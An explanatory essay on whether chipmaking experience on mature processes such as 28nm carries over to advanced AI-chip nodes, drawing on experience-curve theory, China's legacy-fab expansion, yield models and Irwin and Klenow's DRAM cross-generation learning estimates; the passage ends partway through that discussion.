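# How far experience in older chip processes speeds progress at the frontier

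## What is an experience curve, and what is claimed for older chip processes?

In manufacturing, an experience curve is the tendency for the cost of making another unit to fall by roughly the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Computer chips follow this pattern, with the complication that chipmakers introduce a new manufacturing process every few years, while factories for earlier processes often keep running for decades. How much does production on the older processes help with the newer ones?

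The question now matters in practice because China is adding older-process factories faster than any other country but is behind in the newest processes, which are used to make AI chips. If experience with older processes carries over to the newest ones, China should catch up in AI chips sooner than its present position suggests. If it mostly doesn't, the older factories matter for cars and washing machines but much less for AI.

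### Wafers, yield and processes

A chip is a small piece of silicon with an electronic circuit built into its surface. Factories make many chips at once by repeating the same circuit across a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. They use light to print each layer's pattern, then etch the surface, implant impurities and lay down metal. They then cut the wafer into dies, and each die that works is one chip.

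Many of the dies on a wafer don't work. The share that do is the yield, and it strongly affects the cost of each working die, because processing a wafer costs about the same whether its dies are good or bad. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 percent of output can be flawed early in a chip's life, and that the failure rate can fall below 10 percent as the maker gains experience. Raising the yield from 10 to 90 percent cuts the processing cost of each working die to a ninth.

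A process, also called a node, is the set of design rules and manufacturing techniques behind a generation of chips. Processes are named by a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 28nm, 7nm or 3nm. A smaller number means a newer process and, in general, more transistors in the same area, though the number is now a label and no longer measures any particular part. The firm that designs a chip often doesn't make it. Nvidia, for example, designs AI processors, and TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan, manufactures them. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. SMIC is the largest foundry in mainland China.

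Many chips gain little from a newer process. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, an analysis of Chinese production, describes older-process chips ranging from off-the-shelf 350nm power components to specialised 28nm microcontrollers, the small computers that control things like car seats. Carmakers want parts with a long record of reliability, and the trade publication Digitimes reports that a car chip often needs a product life of 10 to 15 years. Rhodium puts the most powerful server, graphics, laptop and phone processors on processes below 5nm. Those processes depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a printing technology that the Dutch company ASML supplies and that China cannot buy. Older processes use deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment, which Chinese factories have.

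Mature chips made up 88 percent of world chip sales by volume in 2023 but 40 percent by value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025). The average chip from a newer process therefore sold for about eleven times as much as the average mature chip.

Definitions of a "mature" chip process differ, even within US rules. The CHIPS Act "guardrails" limit expansion in China by companies that take its subsidies. Under these guardrails, a processor or other logic chip is legacy if it belongs to the 28nm generation or older (Code of Federal Regulations, *Legacy semiconductor*), while memory chips have separate thresholds. US export controls set the line at 16/14nm and count anything larger as legacy, so a 22nm chip can be legacy under the export controls but not under the guardrails. Chinese policy treats 28nm as advanced, according to the Congressional Research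 Service. From here on, "mature" has its most common meaning, 28nm and larger, and "advanced" means the 7nm class and smaller, the processes used to make AI chips.

Figures for China's share also need care because they measure different things. Rhodium puts China at about 31 percent of world legacy production at the end of 2023, up from 17 percent in 2015, and cites a forecast of 39 percent of capacity by 2027 from the research firm TrendForce. The journalist Lim (2024), in *China is poised to dominate the market for legacy chips*, cites a TrendForce figure of 33 percent by 2027, but this is the share of mainland Chinese firms. Foreign companies also own factories in China, and SMIC doesn't automatically gain what their engineers learn there.

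### The curve and its doublings

The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright described the first such curve in 1936, from the cost of building aeroplanes. In symbols:

cost = a × E^(−b)

E is experience, which in practice means cumulative past output. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling E multiplies cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting value of E. Each doubling therefore cuts cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate.

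If b = 0.32, then 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, so each doubling of experience cuts unit cost by about 20 percent, close to the average that Irwin and Klenow estimated for memory chips. Ten doublings, which require 1,024 times as much cumulative output, cut unit cost by roughly 90 percent, to about 0.11 (0.80^10) of its starting level.

Experience doubles quickly in a new process and slowly in an old one because it is measured by cumulative output. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 wafers every month. Its experience doubles between the end of month one and the end of month two, again by month four, and again by month eight. The doubling that starts at the end of year ten finishes at the end of year twenty. With b = 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, so a reduction that takes one month at the start later takes a decade.

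It is harder to say how much of the fall in costs comes from learning. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested the curve on 51 products and technologies. It forecast costs reasonably well, but assuming that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year usually worked about as well. For many products, cumulative output grows at a steady exponential rate, so experience increases in step with time and the data can't separate their effects. Causation can also run the other way, because lower prices attract more buyers and so raise output.

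Our World in Data's *Learning curves* cites a study of arms production in the Second World War to address that last problem, because military need, not price, determined orders. Costs did fall faster while output surged, but experience explains only about half of the decline, and the rest follows a general trend over time. The effect of experience is also hard to isolate for chips, because a firm that made huge numbers of old chips and then did well with new ones has usually also had more time, done more research and acquired better machines.

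### Mature chips as a "base"

An experience curve describes only one product made in one way. The broader claim about older processes is that making chips on them also makes a newer process cheaper or available sooner.

The fullest recent argument for this is *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.* (2025), an essay by He Pengyu, a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University. He Pengyu is not a prominent figure in chip policy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Encircling the West*, but the essay spread widely online in China, and it spells out reasoning that is mostly unstated in official strategy.

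The argument for older processes is that competing in mature chips forces a latecomer to become good at manufacturing, possibly better than the leaders. Leading firms control the advanced market, where prices are high enough that they can profit even with high costs and fairly small volumes. Mature chips sell cheaply in enormous numbers, so only firms with low costs and high yields last. The main historical example is Japan, whose firms went from making calculator chips to dominating the memory market. Companies also need sales to sustain large research budgets. He Pengyu notes that SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2024 was double that of the same quarter in 2020, with over 90 percent of its capacity in use.

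The expansion has also brought orders to Chinese suppliers of machines, materials and design software, who had typically held 10 percent or less of their home market. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, grew its revenue nearly tenfold from its 2017 level. On this view, mature chips are a "base" (*genjudi*, the Chinese word for the Communists' wartime base areas) from which to advance into high-end chips.

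The argument comes with the proviso that China must follow a "twin-track approach", building up mature chips while continuing to develop its own advanced ones. The Jamestown Foundation reads the essay as treating dominance in mature chips as necessary but not sufficient. This position is sensible but hard to test, because if a country does both and then advances, the advanced programme alone may be responsible for the progress. Most of the essay's evidence concerns the growth of the mature business. The only evidence linking that growth to advanced chips is the Japanese example and a general statement that stronger suppliers supported breakthroughs, with no figures for yields or costs.

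The essay puts the growth in China's chipmaking capacity at 12 percent in 2023. If cumulative output on mature processes grew at the same pace, experience would double about every six years, and with b = 0.32 costs would fall by about 3.5 percent a year. That would help makers of microcontrollers, but AI chips would benefit only from the experience that carries over to frontier processes.

Others more or less assume that experience with older processes carries over to newer ones. The analyst Chim Lee told Lim that Chinese firms have to "start with the mature nodes" and scale up gradually. The Congressional Research Service cites several unnamed experts for an overlap of "up to" 80 percent in technology from one node to the next. That figure covers only a single step. The usual sequence from 28nm to 7nm has four steps (20, 16/14, 10 and 7), and if each kept 80 percent of the previous node's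 technology, about 41 percent of the 28nm technology would remain at 7nm. An 80 percent overlap in technology also doesn't imply an 80 percent saving in cost, because most of the difficulty may be in the new part.

### The "technology driver"

An earlier version of this idea dates from the 1980s, when Japanese firms were pushing American ones out of the market for DRAMs, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data. Many Americans thought DRAMs were the "technology driver" of the whole industry. In 1987 a federal working group, quoted by Irwin and Klenow, wrote that learning from a technology driver could carry over to another chip and give it "better starting yields, faster yield improvement", and often better final yields. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), a sceptical look back, summarises the fear that a firm that stopped making memory chips would soon falter in more specialised chips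 too.

Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, gives two reasons why DRAMs were good products to learn on. A 256K DRAM is mostly one simple memory cell repeated 256,000 times, so it works like a test pattern on which engineers can see their results clearly. Firms also made DRAMs by the million, which gave them many chances to correct mistakes. But Webre adds that other memory chips could serve the same purpose, and that many American firms still made those. Irwin and Klenow raise a more basic objection, taken from a 1988 study by Kimura, that what firms learn from making one product tends to apply only to that product, because each device needs its own fabrication steps and its own masks (the stencils for printing the circuit).

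The broadest version of the claim is in the Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), which already contains nearly all the elements of the Chinese essay. The board's task force, which advised the Pentagon, called high-volume production the key to leadership in semiconductors. It expected other kinds of chip to follow DRAMs abroad, and it warned that the American equipment industry might not survive without revenue from mass production at home.

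One large difference is that DRAMs were a frontier product in 1987. The task force described the one-megabit DRAM as the most advanced memory chip on sale, with state-of-the-art demands on the factory. It noted that each new generation, arriving about every two and a half years, had required entirely new tooling. So the American claim was that a firm learns to make other chips and the next generation by producing in volume at the frontier. He Pengyu claims that a firm learns this by producing in volume well behind the frontier, which someone could doubt while accepting the American claim.

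### Three channels

Both versions combine three mechanisms that can succeed or fail independently. Work on older processes might teach the chipmaker, pay for its advanced work, or train its suppliers.

Teaching is the one closest to the experience curve. A simple way to write it is to let a fraction s of old experience count towards the new process:

new cost = a × (E_new + s × E_old)^(−b)

Suppose a firm has made 10 million wafers on old processes, and s is 0.01. Its old experience is then worth 100,000 wafers of experience on the new process. When the firm has made only 10,000 new wafers, its costs are about 54 percent lower than they would be without the old experience (still taking b as 0.32). After a million new wafers, the advantage falls to 3 percent. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for any small s: experience from older processes gives the firm a head start, which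 fades as it learns from the new process. A test would compare firms with the same output on a new process but different amounts of older experience, and see whose yields start higher.

Funding works differently, since money is equally useful whichever process earned it. If sales of mature chips fund advanced research, the relevant measure is profit, and a firm with decades of experience could make very little. A government can also fund the research directly, in which case the older factories aren't needed for this purpose.

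Learning can happen at a chipmaker's suppliers. For example, a toolmaker sells an etching machine to a 28nm factory, finds out what goes wrong in daily use, and builds a better one. This helps with advanced chips only if the better machine, or its successor, can do the steps that an advanced process requires.

A country's total mature capacity matters more for some of these channels than for others. China's is divided among many companies, including SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip. What Nexchip's engineers learn helps SMIC only if that knowledge spreads to SMIC, and Nexchip's profits don't pay for SMIC's research. But a Chinese toolmaker can sell to all of these companies, so if the number of Chinese factories matters, it seems most likely to matter through toolmakers.

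### Whose frontier?

"Speeding up the frontier" can mean speeding progress at the world frontier, the most advanced process in volume production anywhere, or at a firm's or country's own frontier, the most advanced process it can run in volume. A firm's or country's own frontier may be years behind the world's. According to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Huawei plans to start making 1.4nm chips by 2031, without EUV machines, while TSMC has said it will mass-produce them from 2028. If both keep to their dates, Huawei will have moved its own frontier a long way without moving the world frontier.

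Experience with older processes could plausibly help a follower catch up without helping a firm at the world frontier advance. The frontier firm is working on problems that nobody has solved, often with machines that nobody has run in volume. A follower knows that its target is possible and roughly how others reached it, and may mainly lack ordinary manufacturing skill, cash, or suppliers that are allowed to sell to it. A large, mature chip industry might provide these. The gap might still not close, because the leader keeps advancing too.

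Even within one country, the frontier can differ by type of chip. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that SMIC makes a Huawei phone processor on N+3, its newest process, using DUV light. The analysts expect yields to be too low for N+3 to be a viable way to make the much larger AI chips used in data centres. Experience on older processes could therefore help China's supply of AI chips simply by raising SMIC's yields on large dies, even if it did nothing to bring forward TSMC's next process.

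## How does a chip factory learn, and which lessons carry over to a newer process?

A factory raises its yield when its engineers find out why dies fail and change the process so that fewer do. Cumulative output roughly measures how many chances they have had to do this. Experience with an older process helps a newer one only if what the engineers learned still applies. A way of keeping dust off wafers helps on any process, but the right gas pressure for one etching step may be useless once that step changes.

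### From a slow chip to a new recipe

*Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré, 2011) gives the example of a factory whose finished chips run too slowly. Each chip has 30 layers, and each layer takes about two days. Engineers suspect a problem in layer 10 and have calculated a possible fix. To test it, they take a batch of 24 wafers that has just come through layer 9, process 14 of them by the new method and 10 by the old one, and compare the results. Using a partly made batch saves 18 days over starting with blank silicon.

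Engineers could then wait for the wafers to finish, but that takes another 42 days, and by then small variations in all the other layers have blurred the comparison. Most chip designs therefore include test structures, extra patterns that let engineers measure the electrical properties of a particular layer and can give them an answer within days. This shortcut works only if they already know which property of layer 10 makes the finished chip slow, and if no later step interferes with the fix. If the result is good, they may change the recipe for all wafers, then check the first full production batches in case they were wrong.

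Hundreds of engineers in each factory run cycles like this all the time, and one factory can have 50 experiments in progress at once. The effort pays because one percentage point of yield can be worth millions of dollars a month.

Some dies fail because a particle landed on them, and others because a step went outside its tolerance, for instance by leaving a film slightly too thick. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry*, note that tolerance failures are the more serious problem in new processes, whose settings engineers don't yet understand well. This limits how much experience with an older process helps, since lessons about cleanliness carry over better than lessons about settings.

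Engineers sum up both kinds of failure in the defect density, D, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre of wafer. If flaws land at random and one is enough to kill a die, the yield for a die of area A is

Y = exp(−A × D)

A × D is the average number of flaws per die, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none. For a die of 1 cm², a defect density of 1.0 gives a yield of 37 percent, 0.5 gives 61 percent, and 0.1 gives 90 percent. A larger die has a lower yield at the same defect density, which matters for AI chips.

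D is the sum of the flaws that each step contributes. Suppose a new process keeps some steps from an old one. An experienced firm has cut the flaws from the old steps to 0.1 per cm², while the new steps contribute 0.9. Its yield on a 1 cm² die is exp(−1.0), or 37 percent. A newcomer also gets 0.9 from the new steps but gets 0.6 from the old ones, so its yield is exp(−1.5), or 22 percent. Experience with the old steps therefore raises yield, but even if the experienced firm made those steps perfect, its yield would reach only 41 percent. Any further gain would have to come from the new steps.

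These numbers are invented, and they probably overstate how much old experience helps, because they are based on the assumption that an old step behaves the same way in a new process. Appleyard and colleagues report that combining existing steps with new ones often produces unexpected results.

### Effort and volume

The best-known study of what drives this learning is Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998). It uses the defect densities of new processes, tracked over time at factories in a University of California, Berkeley, project. The factories made memory, logic and custom chips. Hatch and Mowery conclude that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to improve yields, not just from volume. A 1995 version of the study, as summarised by Appleyard and colleagues, makes the slightly weaker claim that volume alone did not determine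 how fast a process improved, and that managers could speed up improvement by assigning more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving.

This evidence is observational, and managers presumably don't assign engineers at random. Large differences between firms also remained after the statistical model accounted for management practices. Still, other data suggest the same thing. At one chipmaker whose records Bohn and Lapré examined, the output needed to raise yield by ten percentage points varied more than twentyfold across learning curves. They attribute the spread partly to better systems and more resources for experiments, and partly to knowledge that engineers brought from other products.

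If effort matters this much, cumulative output overstates what a long-running factory learns. In the normal pattern that Bohn and Lapré describe, every wafer is an experiment when a chip process is new. Later, experiments are limited to a quota, such as 5 percent of wafers, and near the end of the process's life there are none. A factory that has run 28nm for a decade may therefore keep adding to its cumulative output while its engineers test almost nothing. Factories have a commercial reason to cut back on experiments. In Manda and Uzsoy's (2019) model of product changeovers, experimental batches give the factory nothing to sell, though they make later batches less likely to stop because of an unfamiliar problem.

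Engineers who bring a new 28nm factory into production get practice at diagnosing failures, even if the process is well known. China has started up many factories, so its engineers are probably learning more from the recent expansion than they would from making the same number of wafers in factories that have been running for years.

A firm with many older production lines also has a reserve of engineers it can move to advanced work. Hatch and Mowery found that a new process draws scarce engineers away from existing processes, which then improve more slowly. But the older lines need engineers too, so if skilled people are the bottleneck, opening another 28nm factory could slow the advanced programme down.

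### Losing knowledge on the way to the factory floor

Firms often develop a new process in a dedicated development facility and then move it to a high-volume factory. Hatch and Mowery found that firms lose some knowledge in this move because that knowledge applies only to the development facility. Firms introduced new processes more successfully when they had a dedicated development facility, when it was close to the factory, and when both had the same equipment.

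Intel uses a policy called "copy exactly" to move a process from one of its factories to another. At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery explained that Intel reproduces the whole system at the receiving factory, down to the placement of machines and the length of pipes. Engineers don't know which details matter, so they copy all of them. If Intel has to do this to move the same process between its own plants, its knowledge of an old process is unlikely to apply in full to a different one.

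Appleyard and colleagues found that factories whose new processes began with very high defect densities struggled to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes in their sample. For 4-megabit DRAMs, which cost about $15 per die before yield losses, they estimated that one early entrant with a poor yield paid almost $14 more per die than the producer with the best yield. Cost differences narrowed over time but remained after three years.

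This somewhat supports the argument for older processes, because it suggests that a head start can last longer than the simple spillover formula implies. However, a factory that starts well may just be better run, in which case it would have done well later even without the head start.

### What changes between 28nm and 14nm

In the 1990s, 50 to 55 percent of the steps in a new chip process were typically new, according to Appleyard and colleagues. They also closely followed two firms, to which they gave invented names. "Supreme Technologies" developed a memory process in which about 90 percent of more than a hundred steps were new, and the project fell roughly a year behind. Its managers later said they should have started with something less ambitious. "Multiplex Electronics" aims to keep at least 70 percent of steps and equipment from one process to the next. It also makes each all-new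 chip design on a process it already understands, then uses a substantially new process to make a smaller version of that chip.

The overlap between processes is therefore partly a choice. If 45 to 50 percent of steps survived each of the four moves from 28nm to 7nm, only about 4 to 6 percent of the original steps would remain. At Multiplex's 70 percent, 24 percent would remain. These estimates are too pessimistic because they assume that every step is equally likely to be replaced. In practice, routine steps such as cleaning tend to survive, while the finest layers change each time. Even so, the estimates are well below the 41 percent that would remain at 80 percent per move, which some experts give as an upper limit.

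When a factory moves from 28nm to 14nm, some of its experience no longer applies because the transistor changes shape. A 28nm transistor is flat. Current flows through a channel at the surface of the silicon, and the gate that switches it on and off lies on top. In a 14nm transistor, called a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped over three sides. The fin's height and width affect how well the transistor works, so the factory has to control the dimensions of a shape it has never made before.

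Printing also changes between 28nm and 14nm. A DUV machine can print the finest wiring of a 28nm chip in one exposure. At 14nm, the finest lines are too close together for that, so the factory builds up the pattern in more than one stage, a method called multiple patterning. Separate exposures have to line up within a few nanometres, and each extra etching or deposition step can add flaws.

The engineering suggests roughly this split:

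| What a firm has learned at 28nm | Its use at 14nm |
|---|---|
| Keeping particles and stray chemicals off wafers | Carries over, though smaller particles now do harm |
| Statistical process control: tracking each machine's results and stepping in when they drift | The method carries over, but engineers must set new limits |
| Metrology (measuring features on the wafer) | Partly carries over; fins need measuring in three dimensions |
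| Diagnosing failures and running experiments | Carries over with the engineers |
| Managing suppliers of machines, gases and chemicals | Mostly carries over |
| Making the coarser upper layers of wiring | Mostly carries over |
| Printing the finest layers in one exposure | Skill with the machines carries over; multiple patterning is new |
| Recipes for flat transistors | Mostly obsolete |

Leading firms introduced EUV lithography around the 7nm class, and the newest processes replace fins with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon. These changes also bring new materials, each of which fails in its own ways.

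General lessons carry over best, and a firm needs to learn them only once. A latecomer that has never run a clean, well-controlled factory can learn a lot from its first 28nm line, but little of this kind from its tenth. Firms can also fail to apply general lessons they have already learned. Supreme Technologies drew up rules from a study of its own past transfers, then broke several of them on its next project. For example, it switched at a late stage to a receiving factory that used a different wafer size.

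China's SMIC is unusual in printing even its advanced chips with DUV, so skill with DUV machines stays useful for longer there than at TSMC. But printing those chips requires multiple patterning, which demands far more precise alignment than anything at 28nm, so ordinary 28nm production gives little practice in the hardest part of the process.

Software might also help old data carry over. Siemens' *An artificial intelligence machine learning (AI/ML) approach with cross-technology node learning* describes a method that uses records from earlier processes to predict where defects will occur in a new one that has produced few failures to study. Siemens sells this kind of software, so its account is weak evidence of how much the method helps.

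### Can skill in an old technology hold a firm back?

Several economic models depend on how much learning carries over. The one that gives most value to experience with older processes is Stokey's *Learning by Doing and the Introduction of New Goods* (1988). According to Siebert's *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (2010), learning in Stokey's model contributes to growth if experience with one generation of a product cuts the cost of the next. Producers can then keep moving to better goods, which is essentially what He Pengyu expects of Chinese chipmakers.

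In Young's (1993) model, learning by doing can improve each technology only up to a fixed limit. Once producers reach that limit, they learn nothing from making more, and further progress needs a new invention. Production still matters for invention, because a new technology is more profitable to invent if experience will lower the cost of using it.

Young's earlier *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade* (1991) applies this to countries. Under free trade, a less developed country may specialise in goods whose production no longer yields new lessons, and so make slower technical progress than it would without trade. A country that supplied the world with 28nm chips and imported its AI chips would be in roughly this position. Export controls work in the opposite direction, because they give Chinese buyers who can't get advanced chips abroad a reason to buy them at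 home.

Jovanovic and Nyarko go further in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996), where skill itself can stop a firm from moving on. Leaving out a constant for random noise, a firm using technology n produces

output = γⁿ × (1 − x)

where γ is greater than 1, so each new technology is potentially better than the last, and x is the firm's uncertainty about the right settings. Practice reduces x towards zero. When the firm moves up one technology, its uncertainty becomes αx + e. Here α is the fraction of the old uncertainty that follows the firm, and e is the uncertainty that the new technology adds.

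Suppose γ = 1.2, α = 0.5 and e = 0.3, and measure output relative to that of a firm with perfect knowledge of the old technology. An expert firm (x = 0) produces 1. Switching would at first reduce its output to 1.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.84, so it keeps the old technology if it looks only at the next period. A less skilled firm (x = 0.5) produces 0.5 with the old technology and would produce 1.2 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.3) = 0.54 with the new one, so it switches. With practice, its output can approach 1.2 and overtake the expert's.

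The expert would have been better at the new technology from the first day, at 0.84 against 0.54. So old experience can improve a firm's performance on a new process and still delay its move there. If firms with a lot of older experience advance slowly, that alone doesn't show that the experience was useless.

Leapfrogging between countries has a similar logic. In *Leapfrogging* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1991; final version 1993), the leading country is so practised with the old technology that a new one doesn't at first look like an improvement. A lagging country has less experience to give up and pays lower wages, so it adopts the new technology and overtakes the leader if that technology eventually proves more productive. *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities* (Brezis and Krugman, 1993) uses the same idea to explain why new cities overtake established ones when past experience is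 irrelevant to a new technology.

Leapfrogging works best when experience with older processes does not carry over to newer ones, but the argument for mature chips as a base depends on it carrying over. If it does, the leader benefits too, and TSMC has long experience of both older and advanced processes. China could still use its older factories to catch up part of the way, but they wouldn't be a reason to expect it to overtake TSMC.

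I doubt that reluctance to switch matters much for SMIC, though it may for a company like Hua Hong that does well selling older chips. These models describe producers who choose whatever is most profitable, but the Chinese government wants advanced chips even at a loss, and export controls mean China can no longer easily import them. The models also imply that a big jump in technology wastes more old skill than a small one, which still applies. This fits a finding in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) that firms with experience in the generation just before a new process were more likely to adopt it, while experience with older generations showed no such link.

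### Forgetting

Firms can also lose experience. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard tested this using records of the labour that went into each Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Labour per aircraft fell at first but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. A standard experience curve can't explain that rise, because it ties labour to cumulative output, which never goes down. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4 percent of its experience each month, which would leave around 60 percent after a year without production. Experience with one version of the TriStar also carried over only partly to a later version, although both were recognisably the same aircraft.

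Forgetting also changes how firms compete. Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010) show in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* that learning and forgetting together can lead to aggressive pricing, and in some cases to one firm dominating the market, rather than simply cancelling each other out.

Benkard's rate of forgetting is probably too high for chips. Building airliners takes a great deal of manual work, so skill is lost when workers leave. Siebert argues that forgetting matters less in capital-intensive industries like chipmaking, where learning mostly improves the manufacturing technology and reduces waste, but doesn't estimate forgetting separately. Engineers at a 28nm factory that never stops are also unlikely to forget how to make 28nm chips. They are more likely to lose their skill at starting up an unfamiliar process, which they may not have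 practised for years.

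## What do studies of memory chips find about learning from one generation to the next?

Economists have measured learning across chip generations mainly in memory chips. Each new generation of DRAMs typically stores four times as much as the one before, so the generations are easy to tell apart. Chips of the same generation are almost interchangeable and sell at one market price, and most makers sell more than one generation at a time. The main studies all find that firms learn quickly within a generation, but their estimates of how much firms carry into the next one range from nothing to more than half the within-generation rate.

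### The 28 percent rule

For years, the standard estimate was that chip costs fall by 28 percent with each doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow traced it through a 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, to a 1974 *Business Week* article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The study used figures from a Morgan Stanley newsletter, comparing the average price of all integrated circuits with the total number made between 1964 and 1975. The estimate therefore described prices rather than costs, for a mix of products in the industry's early years, but economists were still using it in models of the DRAM trade in 1988.

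Other early estimates used very little data. One study got 24 percent from nine annual observations. Another got 19 percent for the 1K DRAM from seven observations and 7 percent for the 4K from six. In 1992 the economist Harald Gruber found no significant learning in DRAMs once the equation also included current output and the passage of time.

### From price to cost

Chipmakers keep their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow had no cost data. They used quarterly figures from Dataquest, a market research firm, on the average price of each type of chip and the number that each of 32 firms shipped from 1974 to 1992. The figures cover seven DRAM generations, from 4K to 16M, with a 5-volt version of the 16K chip counted separately. On average, 18 firms made each type.

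To get from price to cost, they assumed that each firm decides how many chips to make in view of what its rivals are making, and that the market then sets a single price. Economists call this Cournot competition. It implies

cost = price × (1 − s / 1.8)

where s is the firm's market share. The 1.8 is an assumption about buyers: if the price drops by 1 percent, they buy 1.8 percent more chips. "Cost" here means the cost of one more chip today, minus what the firm will save later because making that chip taught it something. A firm can therefore sensibly sell below its current cost for a while.

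The correction for market share matters a lot. The cost of a firm that is alone in the market is 44 percent of the price, while the cost of a firm with a tenth of the market is 94 percent. If nine equal rivals join the first maker of a new chip, the price falls by 53 percent even if nobody's cost changes. Anyone fitting an experience curve to prices alone would count that fall as learning.

But because all firms face the same price, the formula's cost estimates for a given quarter differ between firms only because of their market shares. A firm with 20 percent of the market has an estimated cost about 9 percent below that of a firm with 5 percent. If old experience raised a firm's yield but the firm had no room to expand, its advantage over its rivals would not appear in the estimates.

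Estimated costs can also change for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chipmakers to cut output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had about the same effect as a 25 percent rise in Japanese firms' costs for 64K and 256K chips, although their factories had not become less efficient.

### Own chips and rivals' chips

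Within a generation, each doubling of experience cut cost by about 20 percent on average, with a range from 14 to 29 percent. Irwin and Klenow counted rivals' output as part of a firm's experience. They estimated that a chip made by another firm in the same country added 0.28 times as much experience as a chip the firm made itself, and a chip made abroad added 0.32 times as much.

A firm learns over three times as much from each chip it makes as from each chip a rival makes, but its rivals together make far more chips. For every 100 chips made worldwide, a firm with a tenth of world output gains 10 units of experience from its own production and roughly 27 from everyone else's.

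The discount on a rival's chips depends on the assumption about buyers. If the assumed value is 1.4 instead of 1.8, a rival's chip adds about 0.2 times as much to a firm's learning as one of its own, and if it is 2.2, nearly 0.4 times as much. The average learning rate hardly changes.

The similar weights for domestic and foreign rivals count against treating a country's total output as its experience. If they held for China, SMIC would learn no more from a wafer made at Nexchip than from one made in Taiwan. Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how the knowledge spread. It might have been through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs or informal conversations. They tested whether joint-venture partners learned more from each other, but their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. Export controls presumably block some of these routes to Chinese firms, which would make domestic rivals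 a relatively more important source of learning for them than they were for a DRAM maker in the 1980s.

Japanese firms learned no faster from experience than others did, whatever else their government's industrial policy achieved.

### The test across generations

Irwin and Klenow then added the previous generation to the measure of experience:

experience = (own new chips + w × others' new chips) + ρ × (own old chips + w × others' old chips)

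The discount on rivals' output is w, and the cross-generation spillover is ρ (rho), the value of an old chip as a fraction of a new one's. ρ corresponds to s in the simple formula for the teaching channel.

The table gives their estimates, with the learning exponent b before and after they added the old generation. As a rough rule, the true value of ρ probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

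| Step | b without old generation | b with old generation | ρ | Standard error of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K to 16K | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 16K to 16K (5-volt) | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| 16K to 64K | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 64K to 256K | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.0001 |
| 256K to 1M | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1M to 4M | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4M to 16M | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

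Experience with the previous generation made a clear difference at only two steps, 4K to 16K and 256K to 1M. The estimate for 16K to 64K is nearly as large as the one for 4K to 16K, but so imprecise that the true value could be zero or 0.7. For the other four steps, ρ is so close to zero that even a firm's entire output of old chips would hardly count as experience with the new ones.

A weight of 0.13 means a firm has to make nearly eight 256K chips to learn as much as it would from one 1M chip. Given the standard error, the true number could be from about four to more than a hundred.

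Taken alone, the weight also exaggerates an experienced firm's advantage over a newcomer, because in this equation newcomers learn from other firms' old chips too. Suppose a firm has made 100 million of the world's billion 256K chips. That output alone is worth about 13 million 1M chips. With w at its estimated value of 0.33, the firm's total old experience, including what it learned from rivals, is worth 51 million 1M chips. A firm that has never made a 256K chip gets the equivalent of 42.5 million from its rivals' output. With b at 0.62, the experienced firm's cost is about 11 percent lower at the start. Once each firm has made 10 million 1M chips, out of a world total of 100 million, the gap falls to 6 percent.

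These output figures are invented, but the estimates of ρ, w and b are Irwin and Klenow's. If those estimates are right, most of the benefit of old production goes to the whole industry, and a firm gains only modestly from having done the production itself.

Irwin and Klenow cite market entry as further evidence. Seven firms with no experience producing DRAMs entered with the 64K generation, while five experienced firms left. According to Siebert's list of producers, the seven were Hyundai, Inmos, Micron, Mosel Vitelic, Oki, Samsung and Sharp. Four more firms entered at 256K and three left. Shin (2020) reports that Samsung was the world's largest memory maker by 1993.

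This shows that firms could enter, and even reach the top, without making earlier DRAM generations, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the spillover. Siebert lists six firms, including Toshiba and Mitsubishi, that entered at 16K without ever having made a 4K DRAM. Irwin and Klenow estimate the largest spillover at that step, yet it had almost as many newcomers as the next step, to 64K.

### How far to trust the weights

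The learning exponent jumps at the same two steps that have a clear spillover. At 16K it rises from 0.49 to 0.85, which raises the learning rate from 29 to 44 percent. At 1M the learning rate rises from 18 to 35 percent. Both new rates are well above the 20 percent average.

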